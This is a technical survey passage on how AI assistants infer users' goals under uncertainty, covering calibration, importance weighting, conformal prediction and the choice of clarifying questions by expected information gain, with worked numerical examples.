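Across three sets of questions, the error for these two readings rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons. At the first answer, stated confidence was less well calibrated than likelihood in seven of nine cases and about equally calibrated in the other two. The researchers examined Llama's answers in detail and found that far more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that the model became more overconfident.

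After the challenge, a small network trained to estimate confidence from Llama's activations had an error of only 2.3 points on TriviaQA. The activations therefore contained information missing from both the stated confidence and the likelihood. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues needed to know which answers were correct to train the network, and an assistant rarely learns a user's true goal so clearly.

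These results concern facts, but users also challenge models about what they want. A user who insists on a wrong capital city provides little evidence about geography, but one who says "no, I wanted the cheaper one" provides very strong evidence about their goal, and the model should give way. This is harder when one message contains both kinds of claim, for example when a user who prefers direct flights also wrongly insists that a flight is direct.

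### Keeping the distribution outside the model

A program can store an explicit distribution over goals and use the language model only for parts of the calculation, instead of relying on the model's implicit belief. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) did this for flight booking, updating a posterior over the user's preferences with each request. Later systems work without a fixed list of preferences.

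*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the explicit system that MindZero was compared with. For each question about a person, a language model proposes a few possible goals and beliefs, and estimates how likely each observed action would be under each of them. A program then multiplies and normalises these estimates using Bayes' rule. With GPT-4o as the language model, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone.

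The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are a language model's estimates, and their errors accumulate. If the model judged each of the walker's steps to be three times as likely under A, instead of twice, the posterior for A would be 0.90 instead of 0.80 after two steps, and 0.996 instead of 0.97 after five.

AutoToM also has to choose a human model, which it does by searching for one with a high score:

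$$U=-H(P)-\alpha\,|M|$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. $|M|$ is the number of mental variables in the model, and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each variable. If the first answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds variables or earlier time steps and keeps the changes that raise the score.

The search often brings in relevant evidence, but it scores models by how certain their answers are rather than by how well they fit the person's behaviour. Suppose a first model gives A a probability of 0.55, and two equally complex alternatives give 0.80 and 0.97. The search would choose the model that gives 0.97, however well each alternative describes people. This happens when the first answer was close to even, which is when an assistant most needs to know that it is unsure. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested accuracy, so the size of this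 effect is unknown.

This requires several calls to the language model for each question. AutoToM makes fewer calls by discarding unlikely hypotheses early; without this step, it used 53% more tokens for about the same accuracy. MindZero avoids most of this computation by doing the checking during training.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the list of goals change during a conversation. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". In the paper's system, GOOD, a language model proposes sets of goals, removes unlikely ones, and compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which is more likely given the dialogue. Each set's score is the share of points it wins.

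This score is not a posterior probability. Suppose three goals remain, and the language model always correctly picks the likelier of two.

| Goal | Posterior, vague user | Posterior, clear user | Score for either user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0 |

The score reflects only the order of the candidates, so it can be the same for a user whose goal is nearly certain and one who has said little. GOOD also calculates a variance for each score, but this shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Adding candidates therefore makes the scores look more certain even when the user has said nothing new.

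Pairwise comparison did help to pick the best candidate. On 30 multiple-choice questions with 20 candidate answers each, it found the right answer every time, while asking a model directly found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the right answer was not guaranteed to be on the list, the accuracy of pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 judgements. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than the systems without explicit goals, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models graded these tasks, and the grades did not measure calibration.

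*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does report coverage, but for personality traits and other features of a user's profile rather than goals. Its system, AI YOU, turns a language model's estimate $x$ and stated confidence $c$ into a Gaussian with variance $1-c$ (never less than 0.001), and multiplies the Gaussians from successive messages. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the belief narrows equally fast whether or not the messages agree.

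AI YOU corrects its reported uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses people with known traits to decide how many values to include in a set. The sets contained the true value 92.1% to 97.6% of the time, against a target of 90%, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. The correction takes very little computation, but it needs users with known traits, and the coverage is an average over users.

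A distribution over goals can also fail to show that the user hasn't decided what they want. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) asked eight language models to estimate people's certainty about their own feelings, such as satisfaction, in negotiations, social conversations and booking dialogues. The models' estimates explained at most 7% of the variation in people's certainty. The researchers had to convert ratings into probabilities to define the right answer, which probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

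### What newer models may change

Most of these measurements come from open models released in 2024, with at most 70 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models inferred hidden facts about the user better, so current models may well do better. There is less reason to expect the overconfidence to disappear, because larger models' probabilities moved further towards the extremes in the coin and medical tasks, and reward training can push probabilities towards 1 in a model of any size.

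Some current models also write out long reasoning before answering. The extra computation for each user could correct errors that a single pass would make, but it also makes token probabilities a worse guide to the model's belief. Once the model has named flight A in its reasoning, it may give A a probability near 1 in its final answer, even if it would have named another flight on a second attempt. A tester would have to run the model many times and count how often it gives each answer.

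Two of the experiments include newer models, and neither shows a clear improvement. In Ma and colleagues' test with 20 candidates, GPT-5.4-mini was right 58.9% of the time and the older GPT-4.1-mini 63.3% when the researchers asked for the most likely answer. When they asked for a distribution, GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.1% and GPT-4.1-mini 55.6%, with standard deviations of 4 to 6 points. In MindZero's GridWorld experiment, the goal predictions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash were too unstable for the helper to save any time.

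## Can the error be corrected when the network is used?

The network's belief can be corrected before an assistant acts on it. A program can do extra computation for the person at hand, or an engineer can prepare a correction in advance. These methods have different requirements and correct different errors.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement: adjust the belief step by step | A human model that a program can evaluate | The amortization gap |
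| Importance weighting: reweight guesses drawn from the belief | The same, and guesses that include every plausible goal | Both gaps |
| Ensembles: average several networks | Several training runs | Errors that differ between networks |
| Conservative training: penalise overconfidence | Training cases with known goals | Overconfidence, on average |
| Conformal prediction: output a set of goals | People with known goals | Coverage, on average |

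### Refining the belief for one person

Refinement starts from the network's approximate posterior and changes it in small steps that raise the ELBO for a single case. Cremer and colleagues used similar steps to measure the amortization gap. When refinement is a routine part of inference, researchers call the method semi-amortized inference.

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, tested this kind of correction with a known, fixed model, as when an assistant has a fixed model of the human. A program generated sequences of symbols from two hidden numbers, and a network learned to infer the numbers. The table gives the negative ELBO on test cases. A perfect belief would reach the lowest possible value, about 19.63.

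| Method | Negative ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 21.77 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 22.33 |
| 20 steps from the network's belief | 20.13 |

Refinement removed about three-quarters of the network's error. The refinement steps alone did worse than the network alone, so the network's starting point mattered. Kim and colleagues also trained the network through the refinement steps, which taught it to produce good starting points. The remaining 0.50 nats of error include any approximation gap, which refinement can't reduce because it searches only within the network's approximating family.

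Training this way also reduced posterior collapse. On a set of Yahoo questions, the belief diverged from the prior by an average of 0.01 nats in a standard model and 7.19 nats in the semi-amortized one.

A network can also learn to make the correction steps. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) trained a network that takes in the current belief and the direction in which the ELBO rises, and outputs a better belief. The network reached better beliefs in fewer steps than standard optimisers, and remained stable for hundreds of steps after training with only 16. The gain in the log probability of the data was small on MNIST (from −84.14 to −83.84 nats) and larger on harder data. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that nine steps of refinement added almost nothing on handwritten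 characters once training was under way, but added more and more on house numbers and clothing.

Each correction step requires evaluating the model again. For goal inference, that can mean more planning, which amortization is meant to avoid.

### Using refinement as a check

Margossian and Blei suggest refinement as an informal test. After training, an engineer runs a few steps of separate fitting for each data point and checks whether the ELBO improves. If it does, the network may be too simple. They warn that training could also have stopped at a poor local optimum, and that in difficult problems the ELBO may take many steps to improve.

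Improvement can be slow, as in the walker example. Suppose a program refines the network's reported belief of 0.97 in A by gradient ascent on the ELBO, adjusting the log odds with a step size of 1. The gradient is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the belief in A, so it is small when $q$ is close to 1. After 5 steps the belief is still 0.96, and the ELBO has risen by 0.02 of the possible 0.13 nats. After 20 steps the belief is 0.88, and it takes about 40 to get close to 0.80. A few steps reveal even less of the error when the network is more overconfident.

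Refinement can also make the uncertainty less accurate. A network trained with the log score covers both peaks of the wine shopper's posterior with one wide Gaussian. Refining this Gaussian with the ELBO reduces its standard deviation from 3.16 to about 2.7, and the Gaussian stays centred on the rejected price. The ELBO rises, but the share of true prices in the Gaussian's 50% region falls from 19% to about 13%.

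### Weighting guesses by the human model

Importance weighting keeps the network's belief as a source of guesses and lets the human model decide how much each guess counts. The program draws goals $g_1,\dots,g_n$ from the network's belief $q$ and gives each the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p(x\mid g_i)\,p(g_i)}{q(g_i)}$$

A goal's corrected probability is its share of the total weight. Jha and colleagues' planner used this method to weight the goals that their network proposed. The method can repair both gaps because the weighted guesses don't have to form a distribution that the network could output.

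In the walker example, the exact posterior for A after two steps is 0.80, but the network gives 0.97 (32/33). A guess of A gets a weight of 0.23 and a guess of B gets 1.83, so each B counts eight times as much as each A. Among 3,300 guesses, about 3,200 are A and 100 are B. After weighting, the 100 B guesses count as 800, so A's share is 3,200 out of 4,000, which is exactly 0.80.

The weights also give a measure of quality, the effective sample size:

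$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the network's belief is exact, all weights are equal and $n_{\text{eff}}=n$. If a few guesses carry nearly all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1. The ratio $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ is called the efficiency. For the report of 0.97, it approaches 50% as the number of guesses grows.

Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, applied this to 42 signals from merging black holes, with 100,000 guesses for each. On one signal, the network's average distance from an MCMC reference was 9.0 thousandths of a nat before weighting and 0.7 after. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the signal and 4.4% with another. Efficiency was often low for recordings with known faults, and it fell to about 0.001% for a recording that contained a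 burst of noise and no signal. Low efficiency can also be a sign that the data are unlike the training data. The network alone usually took less than a minute, but weighting took up to an hour with the first model and about ten hours with the second.

More recent work has made this much faster. In *Physics-Guided Recursive Self-Improvement of Amortized Bayesian Inference Across Physics*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write and revise inference algorithms for six scientific fields, using the weights to score each version. On 36 real observations, the weighted beliefs differed from long MCMC runs about as much as two such runs differed from each other. Processing all 36 took 48 seconds, compared with about 90 days for MCMC. The approach requires a model that a computer can evaluate about 100,000 times per second, and a model of a person that must compute a plan for each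 goal is usually far slower.

### When the weights hide the error

Weighting can correct only guesses that the network makes. If the program draws 20 goals from a belief that gives A a probability of 0.97, the probability that all of them are A is $(32/33)^{20}=0.54$.

| Guesses of B among 20 | Probability | Corrected belief in A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 1.00 | 20 |
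| 1 | 34% | 0.70 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.53 | 7.9 |

More than half the time, the correction raises the probability from 0.97 to 1, and the effective sample size is at its maximum even though the answer is at its worst. The program would need about 150 guesses to reduce the chance of missing B to 1%, or about 4,600 if the network gave B a probability of 0.001.

Underconfidence is much easier to correct than overconfidence. Twenty guesses from the underconfident report of 0.576 almost always include both goals, and its efficiency is 83%. This is one reason Dax and colleagues train with the log score, which heavily penalises a network for ruling out a possible answer. If an ELBO-trained network reports only one peak of a posterior, weighting its guesses cannot restore the peaks it missed.

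Liang and colleagues note that their check "cannot see a mode that no draw reaches", so a wrong belief can pass it. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) likewise describes the effective sample size as a measure of "weight degeneracy" (how unequal the weights are) "rather than posterior accuracy".

Statisticians also use a diagnostic called Pareto $\hat k$, which estimates how strongly the largest weights dominate. Values above 0.7 commonly signal an unreliable result. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026), even with 500 million guesses, 25% of tasks with little data exceeded this limit, compared with 2.1% of tasks with plenty of data. An assistant also has little data when it has just met someone.

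The problem can be severe when the answer combines many yes-or-no choices, such as which objects a person wants on the table. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) studies a similar case, choosing which variables belong in a statistical model. In one experiment, ordinary weighting made the probabilities from an ELBO-trained belief less accurate, and only 16% of the runs had an acceptable $\hat k$. Adapting the source of guesses before the final weighting raised that share to 56%.

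Engineers sometimes cap the largest weights to keep them from dominating. In the walker example, capping B's weight at four times A's raises the efficiency from 50% to 82%, but the corrected belief settles at 0.89 instead of 0.80. Capping does not always leave a belief overconfident. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) reports corrected beliefs that were slightly too wide in its applications, and considers this the safer error.

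### What an observer network lacks

Refinement and importance weighting both require $p(x\mid g)$, the probability of the observed behaviour given a goal. A network trained only to predict behaviour, such as the ToMnet, doesn't provide this for a goal an engineer names, because its internal description of the person may not correspond to goals. A network trained to report goals directly doesn't provide it either, so the engineer must still have the simulator that generated the training data and be able to calculate probabilities with it.

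A second network or, as in AutoToM, a language model can estimate the missing probabilities. The corrected belief then contains the errors in those estimates.

Even with an explicit model of human behavior, a perfect correction gives only the posterior under that model, which is still overconfident if real people are less reliable than the model assumes.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble can be used without a human model and requires one pass through each network. In tests by Hermans and colleagues, ensembles consistently raised coverage but did not always remove overconfidence.

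Averaging can also discard information. Suppose one network uses only a walker's first step and another only the second, and both are calibrated. After two steps towards A, each gives A a probability of 0.67, and so does their average. But 80% of these walkers are going to A. The ensemble is underconfident, although neither member is, because averaging does not combine the two steps as separate pieces of evidence.

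### Training networks to be cautious

Engineers can also discourage overconfidence during training, which adds no computation when the network is used. Balanced training does this for neural ratio estimation, in which a classifier learns to distinguish true pairs of goal and behaviour from random pairs. An exact classifier's average outputs on true and random pairs add up to 1. Balanced training penalizes the squared difference between this sum and 1.

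For walkers who take both steps in the same direction, the sum is 0.90 if the classifier implies the overconfident belief of 0.97, and 1.02 if it implies the underconfident belief of 0.576. The penalty is more than 30 times as large for the overconfident classifier. But a classifier that ignores the behaviour also has a sum of exactly 1, so the penalty encourages caution, and only the ordinary training objective rewards learning from the behaviour.

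Falkiewicz and colleagues add a coverage term to the training loss instead. They estimate how often the network's regions contain the true value and penalise any shortfall from the stated level, using an approximation of this frequency that changes smoothly with the network's weights. They report that, on six benchmark problems, coverage and posterior density at the true value were competitive with or better than earlier methods. Laplante and colleagues train for the worst case among distributions close to the training sample, so that the network relies less on chance features of that sample.

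Making a belief more cautious makes it less sharp, and the loss is large when the approximating family has the wrong shape. The standard deviation of the wine shopper's wide Gaussian would have to grow from 3.16 to 4.45 for its 50% region to contain the true price half the time. Its 30% region would still contain the true price only 10% of the time. For every region to contain the true price at least as often as its stated probability, the standard deviation would have to be 90. The plausible prices lie around −3 and 3, so an assistant would learn nothing from such a belief. A network that can output two peaks would not have to give up any sharpness.

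These penalties require cases where the goals are known, which usually come from a simulator. If the simulator's model of human behavior is wrong, the network can still be overconfident about real people.

### Sets of goals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction corrects the network's output without changing the network. The assistant reports a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right one, however inaccurate the network's probabilities are.

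*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, it should ask which one. A language model proposes up to four next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The probability the model assigns to each label is used as its confidence in that option.

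To calibrate the robot, the researchers collect $N$ scenarios in which they know the right option. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. For a target error rate $\epsilon$, they take the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$-th smallest score, called $\hat q$. In a new scenario, the robot forms a set of every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If the set has exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

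If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If people always answer the robot's questions correctly, the robot also completes at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of tasks.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give lower coverage. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate their 400 scenarios for about 89% coverage, to be 99% sure of at least 85%. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest probability that the model gave to a right option at any step, because the steps depend on each other and can't count as separate cases.

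In simulated and real robot tasks, the method met the targets with 10% to 24% less help than the baselines. Later systems, including AI YOU, apply the same idea to beliefs about users.

### What the guarantee averages over

Suppose an engineer calibrates the overconfident walker network on many walkers, each observed for two steps, so that it outputs a set of goals that includes the true one for a target of 85% of walkers. The network gives the true goal a probability of 0.97 for four walkers in nine, 0.50 for another four, and 0.03 for one. If the set contains every goal with a probability of at least 0.50, it includes the true goal for eight walkers in nine, or 89%. When both steps go the same way, the set contains one goal and the assistant acts, and when they go in opposite directions, the set contains both goals and the assistant asks.

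The overconfidence does no harm here, because the method depends only on the order of the probabilities and the exact posterior would lead to the same sets. But the 89% is an average over two groups. The set always contains the true goal when the assistant asks, and the assistant is right only 80% of the time when it acts without asking, which is below the target. If the engineer raises the target to 90%, the threshold drops to 0.03 and the assistant asks everyone.

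The same averaging hides differences between people. If one walker in ten is a visitor who steps at random, overall coverage is still 87.5%, but coverage for visitors is 75%. The assistant is then right about only half of the visitors it doesn't ask.

Unlike all the other remedies, calibrating on real people can compensate for a wrong human model. If real walkers step towards their goal with probability 0.6, a threshold of 0.50 covers only 84% of them. An engineer who calibrated on these walkers would get a lower threshold, and the assistant would ask everyone. If the engineer calibrated on simulated walkers instead, the threshold would stay at 0.50, and the assistant would be right about only 69% of the walkers it didn't ask.

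The guarantee also lapses if the people change after calibration. For example, the assistant may meet a new kind of user, or its own help may change how people behave. Calibrating separately for each group restores the guarantee within groups, but the engineer must know which groups matter and have enough people in each. A calibration set of 400 walkers would contain only about 40 visitors. With a target of 85%, the visitors' threshold would probably be 0.03, and the assistant would ask every visitor where they were going.

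## Is the uncertainty good enough to choose questions by?

An assistant that uses conformal prediction asks whenever its prediction set contains more than one goal, regardless of how burdensome the question is or how much depends on the answer. An assistant with a probability for each goal can weigh both factors, provided the probabilities are right.

### What a question is worth

Expected information gain (EIG) is the amount by which an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty, on average. Let $q(g)$ be the current belief about the goal, $x$ a question, $y$ the answer, and $H$ the entropy of a distribution. Then

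$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H[q(g)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[q(g\mid x,y)]=H[q(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{g}\,H[q(y\mid x,g)]$$

The first form measures how much the answer narrows the assistant's belief about the goal. The second, equivalent form is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the goal.

Suppose the assistant asks the walker "A or B?" and the walker answers truthfully. The answer removes all uncertainty, so the expected information gain (EIG) equals the entropy of the belief before the question. After two steps towards A, the exact posterior gives A a probability of 0.80 and the EIG is 0.50 nats. The network gives A a probability of 0.97, so its EIG is only 0.14 nats.

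Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, treat information gain as one case of a general rule, which is to choose the question with the highest expected utility. Another case is the value of information, which counts only improvements in what the assistant then does:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,g)\mid x,y]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,g)]$$

Here $U(a,g)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ when the goal is $g$.

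The two measures can rank questions differently. Suppose an assistant is ordering a cake for someone who is equally likely to want any of four flavours, and choosing the wrong flavour loses 1 point. There is also a 5% chance that the person has a nut allergy. A cake with nuts loses 100 points if the person is allergic, and a cake without nuts loses 2 points if they aren't. If the assistant can't ask about allergies, it should leave out the nuts, which loses 1.9 points on average.

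| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which flavour? | 1.39 nats | 0.75 points |
| Do you have a nut allergy? | 0.20 nats | 1.9 points |

A question can also have a positive information gain but no value. Suppose the assistant can't ask the walker anything. Watching one more step has an EIG of 0.04 nats, but A will still be the more likely goal whichever way the walker steps, so the assistant will help with A. Watching three more steps has value, because three steps towards B would change the assistant's choice. An assistant that considers only one observation at a time would miss that value.

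### Asking or acting

Suppose helping the walker with the right goal earns 10 points, helping with the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 1. If the assistant believes A with probability $p$, helping with A earns $20p-10$ on average. Asking first always earns 9, because the assistant then knows the goal. So asking is better than helping with A when $p$ is below 0.95.

| Steps towards A | Exact posterior for A | Average points from acting now | Points from asking first |
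|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 9.4 | 9 |

With the exact posterior, the assistant should ask unless it has already seen five steps. With the network's belief of 0.97, it acts after two steps, expecting 9.4 points. It earns 6 on average, 3 fewer than if it had asked.

In general, if the right help earns $b$, the wrong help loses $l$ and asking costs $c$, the assistant should ask when

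$$p<1-\frac{c}{b+l}$$

The network's error therefore matters only when asking costs between 0.61 and 4 points. Below that range, the assistant asks even at a probability of 0.97, and above it, the assistant should act even at 0.80. Within the range, the network's assistant acts when it should ask.

### How a wrong belief spoils the questions

Overconfidence can also change which question comes first. If the cake assistant put the chance of an allergy at 0.5% instead of 5%, it would value the allergy question at 0.5 points, less than the flavour question. If each question took away 1 point, it would ask neither, serve nuts, and lose an average of 5 points to the allergy. An exact assistant would give up 1 point to ask about the allergy. The choice of questions can also stall when the reported width hardly responds to the evidence, as with AVRIL.

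An underconfident assistant asks too many questions. If it gave A a probability of 0.90 after five steps, it would ask and earn 9 points instead of 9.4. In this example, asking an unnecessary question can lose at most 1 point, while failing to ask a necessary one can lose up to 9. But the calculation leaves out that real people may get annoyed and stop answering.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) reports a form of pestering in which a film recommendation program repeats questions the user has already answered. A simulated user has hidden weights for eight film attributes and answers ten questions about which of two films it prefers. The user always answers consistently, but the program assumed that answers could be slightly random. Repeating a question therefore still had a positive expected information gain (EIG), and the program did so on 6% of turns.

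Mistaking action noise for goal uncertainty leads to questions whose answers give no information. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with Twenty Questions, a game in which a player asks questions to identify a hidden person or thing. The numbers are illustrative and in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Question about a hidden famous person | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if we knew the person | Expected information gain |
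|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

An assistant that asks the question whose answer it can predict least well would rate these questions almost equally. It needs to forecast the answer for each possible goal to identify the music question as useless. The film task is a poor test of this failure because its user answers consistently. Li and colleagues found no clear difference there between choosing the question with the least predictable answer and choosing the one with the highest EIG.

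The queries chosen with variational preference learning showed that an assistant can rank questions well even if its beliefs aren't calibrated. But to decide whether to ask a question at all, it has to weigh the question's value against the burden of asking it, so the size of the uncertainty matters.

### What assistants learn before they commit

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find out what a user wants before starting work. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full situation and has to infer it from clues. Here the hidden part is the user's task. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant can ask questions until it commits to a task.

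After each turn, the researchers asked the assistant in a separate conversation to rank 15 candidate tasks. When they committed, the 14 models on average ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

The models differed most in when they stopped asking. GPT-5.4 committed to an answer after about one or two turns in every domain, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine. For some models, the researchers also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to the letters labelling the candidates. They measured the entropy of that belief on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all candidates equally likely). Over a shopping conversation, the entropy barely changed for the GPT-5.4 models and fell by 0.29 for Qwen3.5-9B.

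Qwen3.5-9B seems to have learned the most from the user, but it chose the right product only 15% of the time. In 53% of conversations it was wrong and confident, where "confident" means that its entropy was below the median.

The walker example shows how a fall in entropy can exaggerate what an observer has learned. Before the walker takes any steps, the entropy is 0.69 nats. We can compare how far it falls after two steps towards A with the information gain a tester would measure using the true goals.

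| Belief in A after two steps | Fall in entropy | Gain measured against the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Network, 0.97 | 0.56 | −0.03 |

The two measures agree for the exact posterior. The network's entropy falls almost three times as much as the exact posterior's over the same steps, but the network's belief ends up slightly worse than the one it started with.

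Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for ranking the right product highly and a small penalty for each turn.

| Qwen3.5-9B on shopping | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| Average turns before committing | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 57.5% |

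Its accuracy rose while the measured fall in entropy halved, so the earlier fall was largely overconfidence. Most of the improvement was in its uncertainty, since it still chose the wrong product three-quarters of the time. Larger models had this problem too. On professional tasks, 7.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were confident and wrong, compared with 16.8% for the 397-billion-parameter version, although the larger model was also right more often.

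The models' questions were also a weakness. In a smaller test with clearer requests and five products, people playing the assistant found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models may have had a poor sense of what they didn't know, or they may just have worded their questions badly.

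The comparison used only five products and simulated users. Dai and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so the results may understate what these models can do with more computation.

### Choosing questions with an explicit belief

A program can choose questions by their EIG instead of leaving the choice to a language model. Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM does this with Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing observations by their expected usefulness. At each turn, a language model lists possible answers to the puzzle and proposes several questions. The program estimates each question's EIG from the model's predicted replies and asks the one with the highest estimate. This raised the success rate in Twenty Questions by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for questions, averaged over several models and kinds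 of target.

Choudhury and colleagues found that the language model's own probabilities were heavily concentrated on a few hypotheses, and that the model often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers. The system therefore prompts for a diverse list, removes hypotheses that conflict with the conversation, and treats the rest as equally likely. This works when answers rule out hypotheses, but it ignores weaker evidence that only makes some hypotheses more likely than others. After two steps towards A, both of the walker's goals are still possible, so this rule would leave the probability of A at 0.5 instead of 0.80.

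Li and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of the belief matters when the question rule stays the same. Their film recommender represents its belief about the eight weights with an uncorrelated Gaussian. After ten questions chosen by EIG, it recommended the user's favourite among 40 unseen films 41.0% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a near-exact method that tracks many weighted guesses about the user.

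The program fits its belief step by step after every answer, without an inference network, so most of this 15-point loss must come from the shape of the belief. But the comparison doesn't separate the belief's effect on the questions from its effect on the final recommendation. On a score based on the recommended film's rank, the programs were much closer (92.9 and 96.5 out of 100), so the approximate one usually picked a good film even when it missed the best.

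### Networks that also choose the question

Calculating the EIG of many questions at every turn is slow, so researchers have amortized this step too. Deep adaptive design, which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network that takes in the questions and answers so far and outputs the next question. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, explain how its training avoids computing a posterior after each answer. The total information gain of a conversation $h$ is the average of $\ln p(h\mid g)-\ln p(h)$, where $g$ is the true goal. A program can estimate $p(h)$ by drawing other goals from the prior, which gives the training objective

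$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{(L+1)\,p(h\mid g_0)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(h\mid g_\ell)}\right]$$

Here $g_0$ is the true goal and $g_1,\dots,g_L$ are the $L$ comparison goals. The objective is never higher than the true gain and approaches it as $L$ grows. For the question "A or B?", asked before any steps, the true gain is 0.69 nats. With one comparison goal, the objective is 0.35, because the comparison goal is the same as the true goal half the time. With ten, it is 0.65.

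Because the objective covers the whole conversation, the network can learn to ask a question that helps only by making later questions more useful. Kriz and colleagues found this in an adapted test where an assistant had to collect initially uninformative context before it could identify a disease. A model rewarded for information over two steps learned to collect the context and did much better than one rewarded for a single step.

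A network trained this way outputs questions but no belief, so an assistant needs another source of probabilities to decide when to stop asking and what to do. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on conversations produced by their film recommender to write down a belief before each question. The trained model found the best film 34.5% of the time, compared with 3.2% before training and 8.5% when trained only on the questions and recommendations.

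The figure was 17.6% when the example conversations contained random questions and 40.9% when they came from the near-exact method. The choice of questions therefore mattered more than the accuracy of the belief behind them, at least for this trained model. A more accurate belief did not always help. In a task about decoding hidden circuits, the success rate was 64.3% after training on an exact Bayesian program's questions and answers, and 92.0% after training on those of the approximate program. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of this difference may be chance.

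The film model's written belief contains only the average weights, with no measure of their uncertainty. These averages are enough to make a recommendation after a fixed number of questions, but not to decide whether another question is worth asking.

### When one network supplies the belief and the question

If a network uses its own belief to choose questions, an error in the belief also affects the evidence that could correct it. A goal with zero probability contributes nothing to any question's expected information gain, so the network won't choose questions in order to test it. Li and colleagues saw this in a word-guessing game, where their trained model keeps a list of the words still possible. In about 2% of games, the model wrongly dropped the secret word from its list and then repeated one wrong guess until its turns ran out.

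Kriz and colleagues produced a similar error on purpose. They trained a model on Twenty Questions with a belief that contained only mammals, then asked it to identify animals in general. Under this belief, "Is it a mammal?" has an EIG of about zero, although it is an excellent first question when the answer could be any animal. On animals that weren't mammals, the model did worse than before training. It also did worse on mammals than a model trained on a broader set.

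A wrong model of how people answer has the same effect. Suppose walkers say yes to "You're going to A, aren't you?" out of politeness, whatever their goal. After two steps towards A, an assistant that assumes honest answers would calculate an EIG of 0.50 nats for this question, the same as for "A or B?". After hearing yes, it would be certain of A and wrong about one walker in five.

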